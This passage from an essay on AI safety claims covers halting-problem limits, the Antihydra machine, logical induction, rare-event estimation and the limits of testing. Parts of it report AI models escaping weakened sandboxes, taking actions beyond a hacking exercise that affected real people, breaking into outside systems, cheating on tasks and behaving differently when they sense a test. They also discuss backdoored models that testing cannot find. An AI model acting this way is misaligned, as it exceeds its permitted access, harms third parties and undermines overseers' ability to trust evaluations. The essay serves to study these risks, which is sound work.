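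The proportion of programs that are unsafe depends on the programming language, and it is easy to design a language that makes it almost any value. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes a variant of C++ in which a program runs normally if the first half of its text consists of spaces and otherwise halts at once. Programmers can still write anything they could write in C++, but almost every text is a program that halts immediately. If halting is the unsafe behavior, nearly all programs in this language are unsafe, but nearly all would be safe if programs without the spaces looped forever instead. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) likewise constructs general-purpose languages in which an algorithm can determine whether a program halts for almost all programs, and others in which no algorithm can.

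One response is to exclude languages that waste space. In an optimal language, the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that for an optimal language, every algorithm for deciding whether programs halt gives a wrong answer or no answer for at least some fixed share of programs, at all sufficiently large lengths. They also prove that the share of programs that halt has no limit as programs get longer, so the long-run share of unsafe programs is undefined in these languages.

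Valmari considers checkers that test whether a program halts, and that may answer "I don't know" but never give a wrong verdict, in languages where a program can carry a block of raw data. For every such checker, a positive share of all programs halt but are left undecided, and another positive share run forever and are also left undecided. "I don't know" therefore covers many safe and many unsafe programs, and the theorem does not give the ratio between them.

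None of these populations resembles real software, which people write on purpose. So the share of random Turing machines that are unsafe is not a valid prior for whether an AI system is unsafe.

### A credence for one program: Antihydra

For a single program it is better to look at what the program does. Antihydra is a Turing machine with six states that starts on a blank tape, and nobody knows whether it ever halts. A contributor to the Busy Beaver Challenge called mxdys reported its odd behaviour in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* shows that the machine in effect carries out this procedure:

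1. Start with $x = 8$ and a counter at 0.
2. If $x$ is even, replace it with $3x/2$ and add 2 to the counter. If $x$ is odd, replace it with $(3x-1)/2$ and subtract 1 from the counter.
3. Halt if the counter has reached $-1$. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The first values of $x$ are 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, and the counter goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9. The machine halts only if the odd values outnumber the even ones by more than two to one at some point. Suppose the machine would open the safe if it halted.

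Now treat each value of $x$ as odd or even with equal probability, independently of the others. The counter then takes a random walk, up 2 or down 1 at each step. Let $P(n)$ be the probability that it ever reaches $-1$ if it now stands at $n$. After one step it stands at $n-1$ or $n+2$, so

$$P(n) = \tfrac12 P(n-1) + \tfrac12 P(n+2).$$

Trying $P(n) = r^n$ gives $r^3 - 2r + 1 = 0$, which factors into $(r-1)(r^2+r-1) = 0$. The roots are $1$, $(\sqrt5-1)/2 \approx 0.618$ and $-(\sqrt5+1)/2 \approx -1.618$, and every solution combines powers of these three numbers. Powers of $-1.618$ grow without limit, which a probability cannot do. The root 1 would add a constant, but the counter rises by half a point per step on average, so the chance that it ever falls to $-1$ must vanish as $n$ grows. That leaves powers of 0.618, and since $P(-1) = 1$,

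$$P(n) = \left(\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\right)^{n+1}.$$

The counter starts at 0, where the formula gives 62%, so someone who knew only the rules should have thought the safe would probably open. After three steps the counter is at 6 and the estimate is 3.4%. Researchers have since followed the procedure for $2^{38}$ steps, about 275 billion, and the counter has passed $2^{37}$. The estimate is now below $2.9 \times 10^{-28{,}723{,}042{,}565}$.

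The counter falls by at most 1 per step of the procedure, so it cannot reach $-1$ within the next 137 billion steps. Any probability estimate for later steps depends on the assumption that odd and even values keep behaving like independent tosses of a fair coin.

There are reasons to believe this. The remainder when the starting number is divided by $2^k$ alone determines which of the first $k$ values are odd and which are even, and each remainder gives a different pattern. If the starting number is drawn at random from $2^k$ consecutive numbers, the first $k$ values therefore behave exactly like coin tosses. But 8 is not a random number, and this argument doesn't cover what happens billions of steps after starting from it. The counter's recorded value after $2^{38}$ steps also fits the assumption, since a fair walk would have brought it to about $2^{37}$. BusyBeaverWiki connects a proof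 of such randomness to Mahler's Z-number problem, an old open question about the powers of $3/2$.

A sensible credence that Antihydra halts is nowhere near as small as the estimate. Write $A$ for the independence assumption. Then

$$P(\text{halts}) \le P(\text{halts} \mid A) + P(\text{not } A).$$

Someone who gives a one-in-a-million chance to a hidden pattern that makes the assumption $A$ false can claim only that the probability of halting is at most about one in a million. That bound is billions of orders of magnitude larger than the probability calculated by assuming $A$, but it is still very low, even though nobody has a proof.

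Brubaker's *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra* credits the mathematician John Conway with coining the word "probviously" for such cases, and gives an example where the reasoning can mislead. The five-state machine that runs longest before halting repeatedly transforms a number and stops when the result leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. One number in three does, so about three rounds are typical. The machine takes 15, which should happen only once in a few hundred tries if the rounds are independent. Researchers know about this machine because they were looking for the longest run, and such a search selects for unlikely outcomes. This selection effect is stronger for a program that somebody has chosen to defeat a checker.

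### The other unresolved machines

Antihydra is one of 1,303 unresolved six-state machines that BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counted on 30 October 2026. If equivalent machines are counted once, the total was 608, down from 964 on 8 September and 797 on 30 September. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, attributes much of the faster progress to AI solvers.

The five-state machines are an encouraging case. The forty or so that were open in 2021 all turned out to run forever, since none beat the record of 47,176,870 steps set by a machine found in 1989. The July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that a project to translate the whole proof into Lean has ended. The last two machines to get a Lean proof were Skelet #17 and Skelet #1, and neither halts.

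We shouldn't expect the same of the six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki lists nine, including Antihydra, that "probviously" run forever, meaning that a probabilistic argument strongly suggests it but nobody has proved it. It lists nine others, and a family of 16 related machines, that probviously halt. One further machine has an estimated 2 in 5 chance of halting and a 3 in 5 chance of settling into a pattern that repeats forever. In September a contributor simulated one of the unresolved machines until it halted.

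The credence that an unproved safety claim is false can be almost 0, almost 1 or 40%, even among machines of the same size that have all resisted proof. Testing does little to separate them. Every remaining machine has run for ten trillion steps without halting, and some that almost certainly halt, on probabilistic grounds, would do so only after more steps than any step-by-step simulation could run. The current record holder among six-state machines halts after a number of steps larger than a tower of powers eleven million tens high.

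In Pérez-Acle's random sample, running for 128 steps without halting was nearly conclusive evidence that a machine would never halt. The two findings are compatible because the unresolved machines are those left after researchers removed every machine that halts soon or has a simple reason to run forever.

### Credences about claims that no proof will settle

The calculation for Antihydra assigns a probability to a mathematical statement, which ordinary probability theory does not allow because it requires credence 1 in every logical consequence of what a person already accepts. The safety of the divisor program followed from ZFC long before anyone had a proof, so under this theory anyone who accepted ZFC would have been irrational to doubt it.

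Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a theory of reasonable doubt about mathematics in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market where a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and the share's price on a given day is that day's credence in the sentence. Meanwhile, a theorem prover keeps proving more sentences. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably fast. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Prices that no trader can exploit form a logical inductor, and the paper gives an algorithm that computes such prices.

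The condition forces prices to reflect patterns before proofs are found. If every machine in some easily generated series halts, a trader who notices can keep buying shares in "this machine halts" while they are cheap, so the prices must approach 1, even if the machines take too long to run. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that speed is the hard part, because anyone can assign 0 to every sentence and switch to 1 when a proof is found. In the long run, this method gives probability 1 to exactly the provable sentences, but it is useless for sentences that have not been proved yet.

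The non-dogmatism theorem says that if a logical inductor's background system can neither prove nor refute a sentence, the probability the inductor assigns to that sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. An example is a program that opens the safe if it finds a contradiction in ZFC, where ZFC is also the background system. If ZFC is consistent, "the program opens the safe" is false, but ZFC cannot refute it. The probability that the program opens the safe therefore does not converge to 0, even though the safe stays closed.

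The other theorem, on learning not to anticipate halting, limits that doubt. Take any easily generated series of programs $q_1, q_2, \dots$ that never halt, and any computable function $f$, however fast it grows. The probability that a logical inductor assigns on day $n$ to "$q_n$ halts within $f(n)$ steps" approaches 0. The series may consist of one program repeated, and $f(n)$ may be $10^{10^n}$, far more steps than anybody could run by day $n$. For the ZFC program, the probability assigned to a violation within any such horizon therefore approaches 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* draws the matching conclusion about proof systems. If a system is consistent, a logical inductor based on it learns to expect no contradiction within any specified time, however long.

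The credence in a violation stays positive even though the credence in a violation by any given time goes to 0. For each number $N$, the theorem prover eventually confirms that the program does nothing forbidden in its first $N$ steps, so the limiting credence in a violation within $N$ steps is exactly 0. The remaining doubt reflects what ZFC cannot rule out and isn't tied to any particular step, so an operator who plans to run the program for a definite time can ignore it.

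*Logical Induction* anticipates the objection that the real difficulty in predicting halting is self-reference, because a program can do the opposite of what someone predicts. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below one half, the price settles close to one half, and no trader can profit.

The theory establishes that good credences about halting are possible in principle, although no algorithm can decide every case. It has serious gaps as a guide to actual credences. Its theorems describe what happens eventually and give no time by which a credence must be accurate. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and the theory gives no credence for a particular AI system.

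### Estimates for neural networks

Mathematicians routinely treat quantities as independent until somebody finds a reason not to, and the Antihydra calculation does the same. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, then at the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment non-profit, called this the presumption of independence. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), they asked whether an algorithm could apply it systematically. Such an algorithm, called a heuristic estimator, would take a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments about its structure, and return a best guess of the quantity's value. A new argument could change that guess, though it could not overturn a correct proof.

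Suppose, for example, that the forbidden event occurs only when two of a network's neurons are active together, and each is active on one input in 1,000. If the neurons are independent, the event occurs on one input in a million. If they respond to the same feature of the input, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. An argument that both neurons respond to the same feature should therefore raise the estimate. A test on 10,000 inputs would probably reveal the difference, but not if each neuron were active on only one input in a billion.

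Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for such rare events on small transformer language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The task was to estimate how often a model would produce a given unlikely output on inputs drawn from a known distribution. One group of methods searches for inputs that lead to the output and then corrects for the bias this introduces. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare case. Both did better than plain sampling, and searching did better than extrapolating. This is somewhat disappointing for the programme, since extrapolation is closer to what a heuristic estimator would do.

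It is also unclear whether explanations of this kind exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025), Neyman turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which map strings of $3n$ bits to strings of $3n$ bits so that no two inputs share an output. The conjecture concerns circuits in which no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. This property is a "never" claim about $2^{2n}$ inputs. In a random circuit, each of these inputs has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of violating it, so we expect about $2^n$ violations. The chance of none is roughly $e^{-2^n}$, which is about $10^{-445}$ when $n = 10$.

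If a circuit does have the property, its structure presumably explains why. Neyman conjectures that a fast verifier can recognise such explanations. The verifier would take a circuit and a short piece of advice. Given the right advice, it would accept any circuit that has the property, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice would make it accept. It would not be sound, because it could accept some of the remaining 1%, nearly all of which lack the property. It would provide something weaker than a proof but more informative than a test. A network that does not produce the forbidden event on any of a vast number of inputs might have such an explanation even if its safety claim had no proof of manageable length.

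The main objection is that an estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong without any sign of the error. Fermat's equation $a^k + b^k = c^k$ is a good test. There are about $N^3$ ways to choose three whole numbers of roughly size $N$. For each choice, $a^k + b^k - c^k$ is a number of roughly size $N^k$, so the chance that it equals 0 is about $1/N^k$. The expected number of solutions of that size is therefore about $N^{3-k}$. For $k = 2$ this grows with $N$, and there are infinitely many solutions. For $k = 4$ it shrinks fast enough to suggest few solutions or none, which is also right. For $k = 3$ each doubling of $N$ adds about the same expected number of solutions, which suggests infinitely many, but there are none in positive whole numbers. A program that opened the safe on finding such a solution would therefore look almost certain to open it, even though it is provably safe.

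Errors in the other direction are just as easy to make. Suppose a program picks two hundred-digit numbers $a$ and $b$ and opens the safe if $(a+b)^2$ equals $a^2 + 2ab + b^2$. Anyone who treats the two sides as unrelated numbers will put the chance of a match at practically zero, but the two sides are equal for every $a$ and $b$, so the safe opens on the first try.

Schoolchildren learn the identity that corrects this second mistake, but showing why the cubic equation has no solutions took a real proof. A trained network contains many uncatalogued relationships, because training adjusts all its weights together. A heuristic estimate for such a network is only as reliable as the arguments it includes. A developer who looks mainly for arguments that lower the estimate will usually find some, and the estimate will then fall whether or not the network is any safer.

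## What a safety claim says about the likelihood of harm

A single run in which a program opens the safe shows that the program is unsafe, but not how often it will open the safe.

Two programs each read a string of 100 bits. The parity program opens the safe whenever the last bit is 1, which is true of half of all inputs. The password program opens it for only one string out of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Both programs are unsafe. With random inputs, the parity program has a 75% chance of opening the safe within two runs. If the password program had received a billion random inputs every second since the Big Bang, the chance that it would have opened the safe by now is about 1 in 3,000.

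The chance that the next run produces the forbidden event is the credence that the program is unsafe, multiplied by the expected rate of the event if it is. If a program has a 1% chance of behaving like the parity program, which produces the event on half of its runs, the chance of the event on any given run is 1 in 200. An operator should prefer a program that certainly has the password flaw, because the event is less likely on each run.

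Estimating the likelihood of harm this way assumes that inputs arrive at random. An attacker who knows which input causes harm can use it on the first try, however rare it is. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that whoever trains a classifier can build in a weakness that can be exploited with a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find the weakness by testing.

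The forbidden event also has to lead to harm. Suppose a program runs $N$ times a day, performs the forbidden event in a share $q$ of those runs, and does harm in a share $h$ of those cases. The forbidden event then causes harm in an average of $N \times q \times h$ runs a day. If the parity program guards an empty safe, $h$ is zero, so the expected number of harmful runs is also zero. If a system runs a billion times a day, breaks its rule once in a million runs, and does harm in one in a hundred of those cases, it does harm ten times a day on average.

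### Rates that people have measured

Companies often run AI agents in sandboxes that limit which files, tools and networks the agents can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help the model finish the task.

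*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Anthropic's November 2026 release, which also came with results from weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. The claim that the model never uses outside credentials or files is false for all three, but Mythos 5 used them about twelve times as often as the newer models. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, because telling two such rates apart would take around 60,000 scenarios per model.

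The rate also depends on which event counts as forbidden. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they go on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models did. Simple changes to the deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%. All these rates come from tests in which the model could get out of the sandbox and had something useful to reach outside it. If one real task in a thousand offered such an opportunity, a rate of 3.1% in the test would become about 3 in 100,000 in use.

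Two other figures for Claude models differ by a factor of millions. The first comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

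The other figure comes from a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other work, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The scan found four break-ins to outside systems and nothing else as serious, a rate of less than one in 100 million. But its first stage flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and among those the rate is about one in 2.3 million. All four break-ins happened in evaluations that the same partner had built and mistakenly connected to the internet, so they are closer to one failure than to four independent ones, and the future rate depends heavily on whether somebody makes that mistake again. The scan may also have missed cases, as an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set that included one of the four incidents.

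Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accepts that the company's models have known misalignment and argues separately that the expected harm from it is low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", because the incidents had made the company less certain.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the best harm statistics of any AI system that acts in the physical world. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles of driving by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, compared with about 203 for human drivers over the same distance, a difference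 far too large to be due to chance.

Waymo's own figures from September 2026 cover 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that the company counts 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Combined with the 82% reduction, this implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

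The human crash rate in this comparison is an estimate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues set out Waymo's method in a 2025 study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles. They took police-reported crashes from the same cities, added an allowance for unreported crashes, and adjusted for where in each city the cars drive. Each adjustment can be wrong. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, urges caution about the method, and Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The average also hides differences between cities. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. Still, errors in the benchmark would have to be very large to close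 a gap of 68%, let alone 82%.

The claim "a Waymo car is never in a crash that injures someone" is false, because there have been about 185 such crashes. But the cars still seem to do much less harm per mile than the drivers they replace. Whether to use an unsafe system depends partly on how much harm the alternative does.

### What a clean test record is worth

Cars crash often enough for people to count the crashes. When a failure is very rare, testers usually see none, and they have to work out how strongly a clean record supports the claim that failure is unlikely.

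If a system fails with probability $q$ on each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-q)^n$, or about $e^{-qn}$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-qn} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three hundred clean trials therefore support a failure rate below 1%, and three million support a rate below one in a million.

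The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aviation regulators want failures that would destroy an aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for one copy and 34 years for 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody can establish such rates this way. If engineers repair the software after a failure, they have a new program, and strictly the count starts again.

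Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In a simple version of the calculation, the tester starts out with every failure rate $\lambda$ equally plausible. After $T$ hours without a failure, the credence in each rate is proportional to $e^{-\lambda T}$, and the chance of a further $t$ hours without a failure is

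$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (T+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda} = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

For $t = T$, this probability is one half. Based on the test record alone, a system that has run for a year without failing has an even chance of getting through another year. Much more confidence than that requires other evidence, such as experience with similar systems or an understanding of how this one works.

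The same limit applies to road deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The calculation used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's 271 million miles would fall just short even if nobody had died.

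The $3/n$ rule also requires that the trials resemble actual use, which is in doubt for AI models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one environment. But if signs of a test can change a model's cheating rate by a factor of about five, a clean record in recognisable tests gives a bound only for such tests.

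Nobody knows how much evaluation awareness changes models' behaviour in general. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

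### Getting below the limit

Confidence in a safety claim can make up for some of the limits of testing. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed systems with a complicated main part and a simple backup that cause harm only if both fail. Suppose tests show that the main part fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup never fails. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most $0.0001 \times 0.01$, or one in a million.

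Multiplying is valid here because whether the backup is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. It was not valid for the failure rates of several verifiers. A finished proof that the backup is safe would be one way to justify the 99%, but the engineers don't need one. They do need their doubts about the two numbers to be separate.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text as it writes, so a tester can often calculate how likely a forbidden answer was even when it did not appear. The search methods that Wu and Hilton tested use these probabilities. They draw inputs from a distribution $g$ that favours the rare output, then weight each result by $f(x)/g(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of the input $x$ in ordinary use. An input that is a thousand times more common in the search than in ordinary use gets a weight of one thousandth.

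*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a model is to produce an unwanted behaviour on the worst of many more queries than anyone has tested. The method measures the probability of the behaviour for each test query, then tracks how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries has a one in ten million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in a million chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of ten million queries will have a one in 1,000 chance. A tester who only read the model's answers to the test queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. In the paper's experiments, such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the test had used.

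The forecast depends on the pattern continuing. It would fail completely for a model with a flaw like the password program's, because the probabilities on ordinary queries give no information about the effect of one secret string.

### Probability bounds that cannot be proved

An engineer who cannot prove that the forbidden event never happens might try to prove that its probability is at most some small number $q$, which can be much easier. Consider a program that tosses 100 coins. If they all land heads, it searches for a contradiction in ZFC and opens the safe if it finds one. Otherwise it stops. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that the program never opens the safe, but it can easily prove that the program does so with probability at most $2^{-100}$, which is less than one in $10^{30}$.

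Even an unsafe program can have a tiny proven bound. Take the random walk from the Antihydra calculation, but with a program that really does toss coins. Its counter starts at 40, each toss adds 2 or subtracts 1, and the safe opens if the counter reaches $-1$. Forty-one subtractions in a row would do it, so the program is unsafe. The formula from that calculation now yields a proven bound:

$$V(n) = \left(\frac{\sqrt5-1}{2}\right)^{n+1}.$$

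This function is never negative and equals 1 at $n=-1$. Its average after the next toss equals its current value, because $V(n) = \tfrac12 V(n-1) + \tfrac12 V(n+2)$. Its starting value, $V(40)$, is about $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$, and if the program stops when the safe opens, the average of $V$ over all possible runs stays at that value after any number of tosses. Every run that has opened the safe contributes 1 to the average and no run contributes less than 0, so the share of runs that open the safe can never exceed $V(40)$, however long the program runs.

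Mathematicians call a function like $V$ a supermartingale certificate if its average never rises. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained one neural network to control a system with random disturbances and a second to serve as the certificate, then checked the certificate rigorously. This works for systems that a few numbers can describe, but nobody has a comparable method for a large language model acting on the open internet.

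Some true bounds on the probability of harm have no proof. *On the Hardness of Analyzing Probabilistic Programs* (Kaminski, Katoen and Matheja, 2019) shows how hard it is to establish such bounds. Upper and lower bounds differ in difficulty, much as proving and refuting an ordinary safety claim do.

If the probability $\beta$ that the safe ever opens is greater than the bound $q$, anyone can eventually confirm it. A program can toss at most $t$ coins in $t$ steps, so it has at most $2^t$ different runs of that length. A checker can run them all and add up the probabilities of those in which the safe opens. This total, $\beta_t$, never falls as $t$ grows, and it approaches $\beta$. So if $\beta$ is greater than $q$, some $\beta_t$ is too, and computing that $\beta_t$ proves that the bound is false.

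No procedure can confirm every true upper bound on the probability of harm. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and opens the safe on heads. On tails, it simulates a machine $M$ on an input $w$ and opens the safe if $M$ halts. The probability that the safe opens is one half if $M$ runs forever and 1 if it halts. A procedure that confirmed every true bound of the form "at most one half" would therefore confirm that a machine runs forever whenever it does, which no procedure can do. If $M$ searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, then the bound of one half is true but ZFC cannot prove it.

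Even Robinson arithmetic can carry out the sum that proves the probability exceeds $q$, because the sum is an ordinary calculation. So if a system containing this arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove the claim "the probability is at most $q$", the claim is true.

The conclusion fails if "at most" becomes "less than". Suppose a program tosses a coin until the first heads. If that takes $m$ tosses, it checks the first $m$ texts for a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and opens the safe if it finds none. If ZFC is consistent, the safe opens with probability 1, so the claim that the probability is less than 1 is false. But ZFC cannot refute that claim, since doing so would prove ZFC consistent, and if ZFC is sound it cannot prove the claim either. Kaminski and colleagues show that strict upper bounds are generally harder to decide. Someone with all the answers to the halting problem could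 decide whether each bound of the form "at most $q$" holds. The same person could eventually confirm every true bound of the form "less than $q$", but could not always recognise a false one.

A limit of $T$ steps removes the difficulty in principle, because $\beta_T$ is a finite sum. But the sum can have up to $2^T$ terms, so for most programs the practical options are a clever certificate or random sampling, and the $3/n$ limit applies again to sampling.

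### Harm after a proof of safety

A proof that the forbidden event never happens still leaves room for harm. The harm in question either comes with the forbidden event or without it, so

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{forbidden event}) + P(\text{harm without the forbidden event}).$$

The proof has no effect on the last term. It makes the second-to-last term zero only if the real system behaves like the mathematical model in the proof.

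In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues published a proof that the handshake a device uses to join a protected Wi-Fi network keeps the encryption key secret and confirms who is taking part. Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that an attacker could replay one message of the handshake to make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat with the same key, which allowed the attacker to decrypt traffic. Nearly every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some version of the attack. Both proven properties still held during the attack, and the attacker never learned the key, but the proof did not model when a device installs the key.

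Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for this kind of gap in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connects each system to its network and disks, where the developers had made wrong assumptions about how the outside world behaves. The study found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

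Following a safety rule can itself cause harm, as an airliner accident shows. A thrust reverser that deploys in flight can bring down an aircraft, so the designers of the Airbus A320 wrote software that released the reversers only when sensors detected weight on both main landing legs. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed in Warsaw on one leg, on a wet runway with a strong tailwind. The other leg touched down about nine seconds later, which delayed the braking. The aircraft overran the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. The reversers had not deployed in the air, so a formal proof that they never would could have been correct, but it would not have prevented the accident.

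Proofs are still valuable despite these cases. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs found by testing compilers, the tools that turn source code into machine code, on randomly generated programs. One of those compilers, CompCert, has a largely verified core, and after about six years of processor time the researchers had not found any case where that core produced wrong code. The few faults they found in CompCert were outside the verified parts. For the events it covers, a proof can therefore lower the failure rate below anything a feasible test could measure. The remaining risk is mostly that the specification or the assumptions are wrong.

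### Proposals to prove bounds on harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety proofs that take account of the world outside the AI system. The scheme needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including the probabilities involved. It also needs a specification of which outcomes count as harmful, and a verifier that checks a proof that the probability of such an outcome is below a chosen threshold.

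Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the scheme works like proof-carrying code. The AI system submits each plan or controller with its proof, and the verifier rejects any without a valid proof, including some that are harmless. The proof doesn't have to cover the large neural network that produced the plan.

A safety proof relies on a world model that may be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that, under the model, a plan causes harm with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the operator has a credence of $\delta$ that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The operator can conclude only that the probability of harm is at most about $\varepsilon + \delta$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is 1%, the bound is about 1%, and a stronger proof would barely lower it. The bound on Antihydra's chance of halting had the same form.

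Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this problem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Their method keeps many candidate theories of the world and judges each action by a cautious theory among those that remain plausible given the data. The resulting bound holds with high probability if the true theory is among the candidates. This assumption is much weaker than assuming the right model from the start, but it is still strong. The method will also block harmless actions whenever a plausible theory predicts harm, and nobody knows how to do the calculation for realistic theories at scale.

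Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that accurate models of the physical world will not be available for the threats people worry about most. A proof is about symbols, so proving something about the physical world requires such a model. Proving that a new molecule will not hurt anyone, for instance, would require an accurate model of human bodies and detailed data about their present state, and biologists are nowhere near having either. This objection seems right for harms that depend on biology or on how people react. It is weaker for a controller on a power grid or in a factory, where engineers already use good physical models and can leave a safety margin for the models' errors.

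By late 2026, AI systems had become much better at finding proofs, so the prover was no longer the main missing piece. But they still could not prove anything about harm until someone supplied a world model and a specification. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed, to develop the tools for this approach.

Leading developers make their safety arguments in words. In its August report, Anthropic calls severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic separately claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. This claim takes the place of a world model in the argument, and no proof supports it.

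## Premises that would connect unprovable safety to danger

An argument from "nobody can prove this AI safe" to "this AI will probably do great harm" needs further premises. People who make the argument usually have some in mind. Yampolskiy states several openly, which makes his version the strongest to examine.

### Yampolskiy's argument

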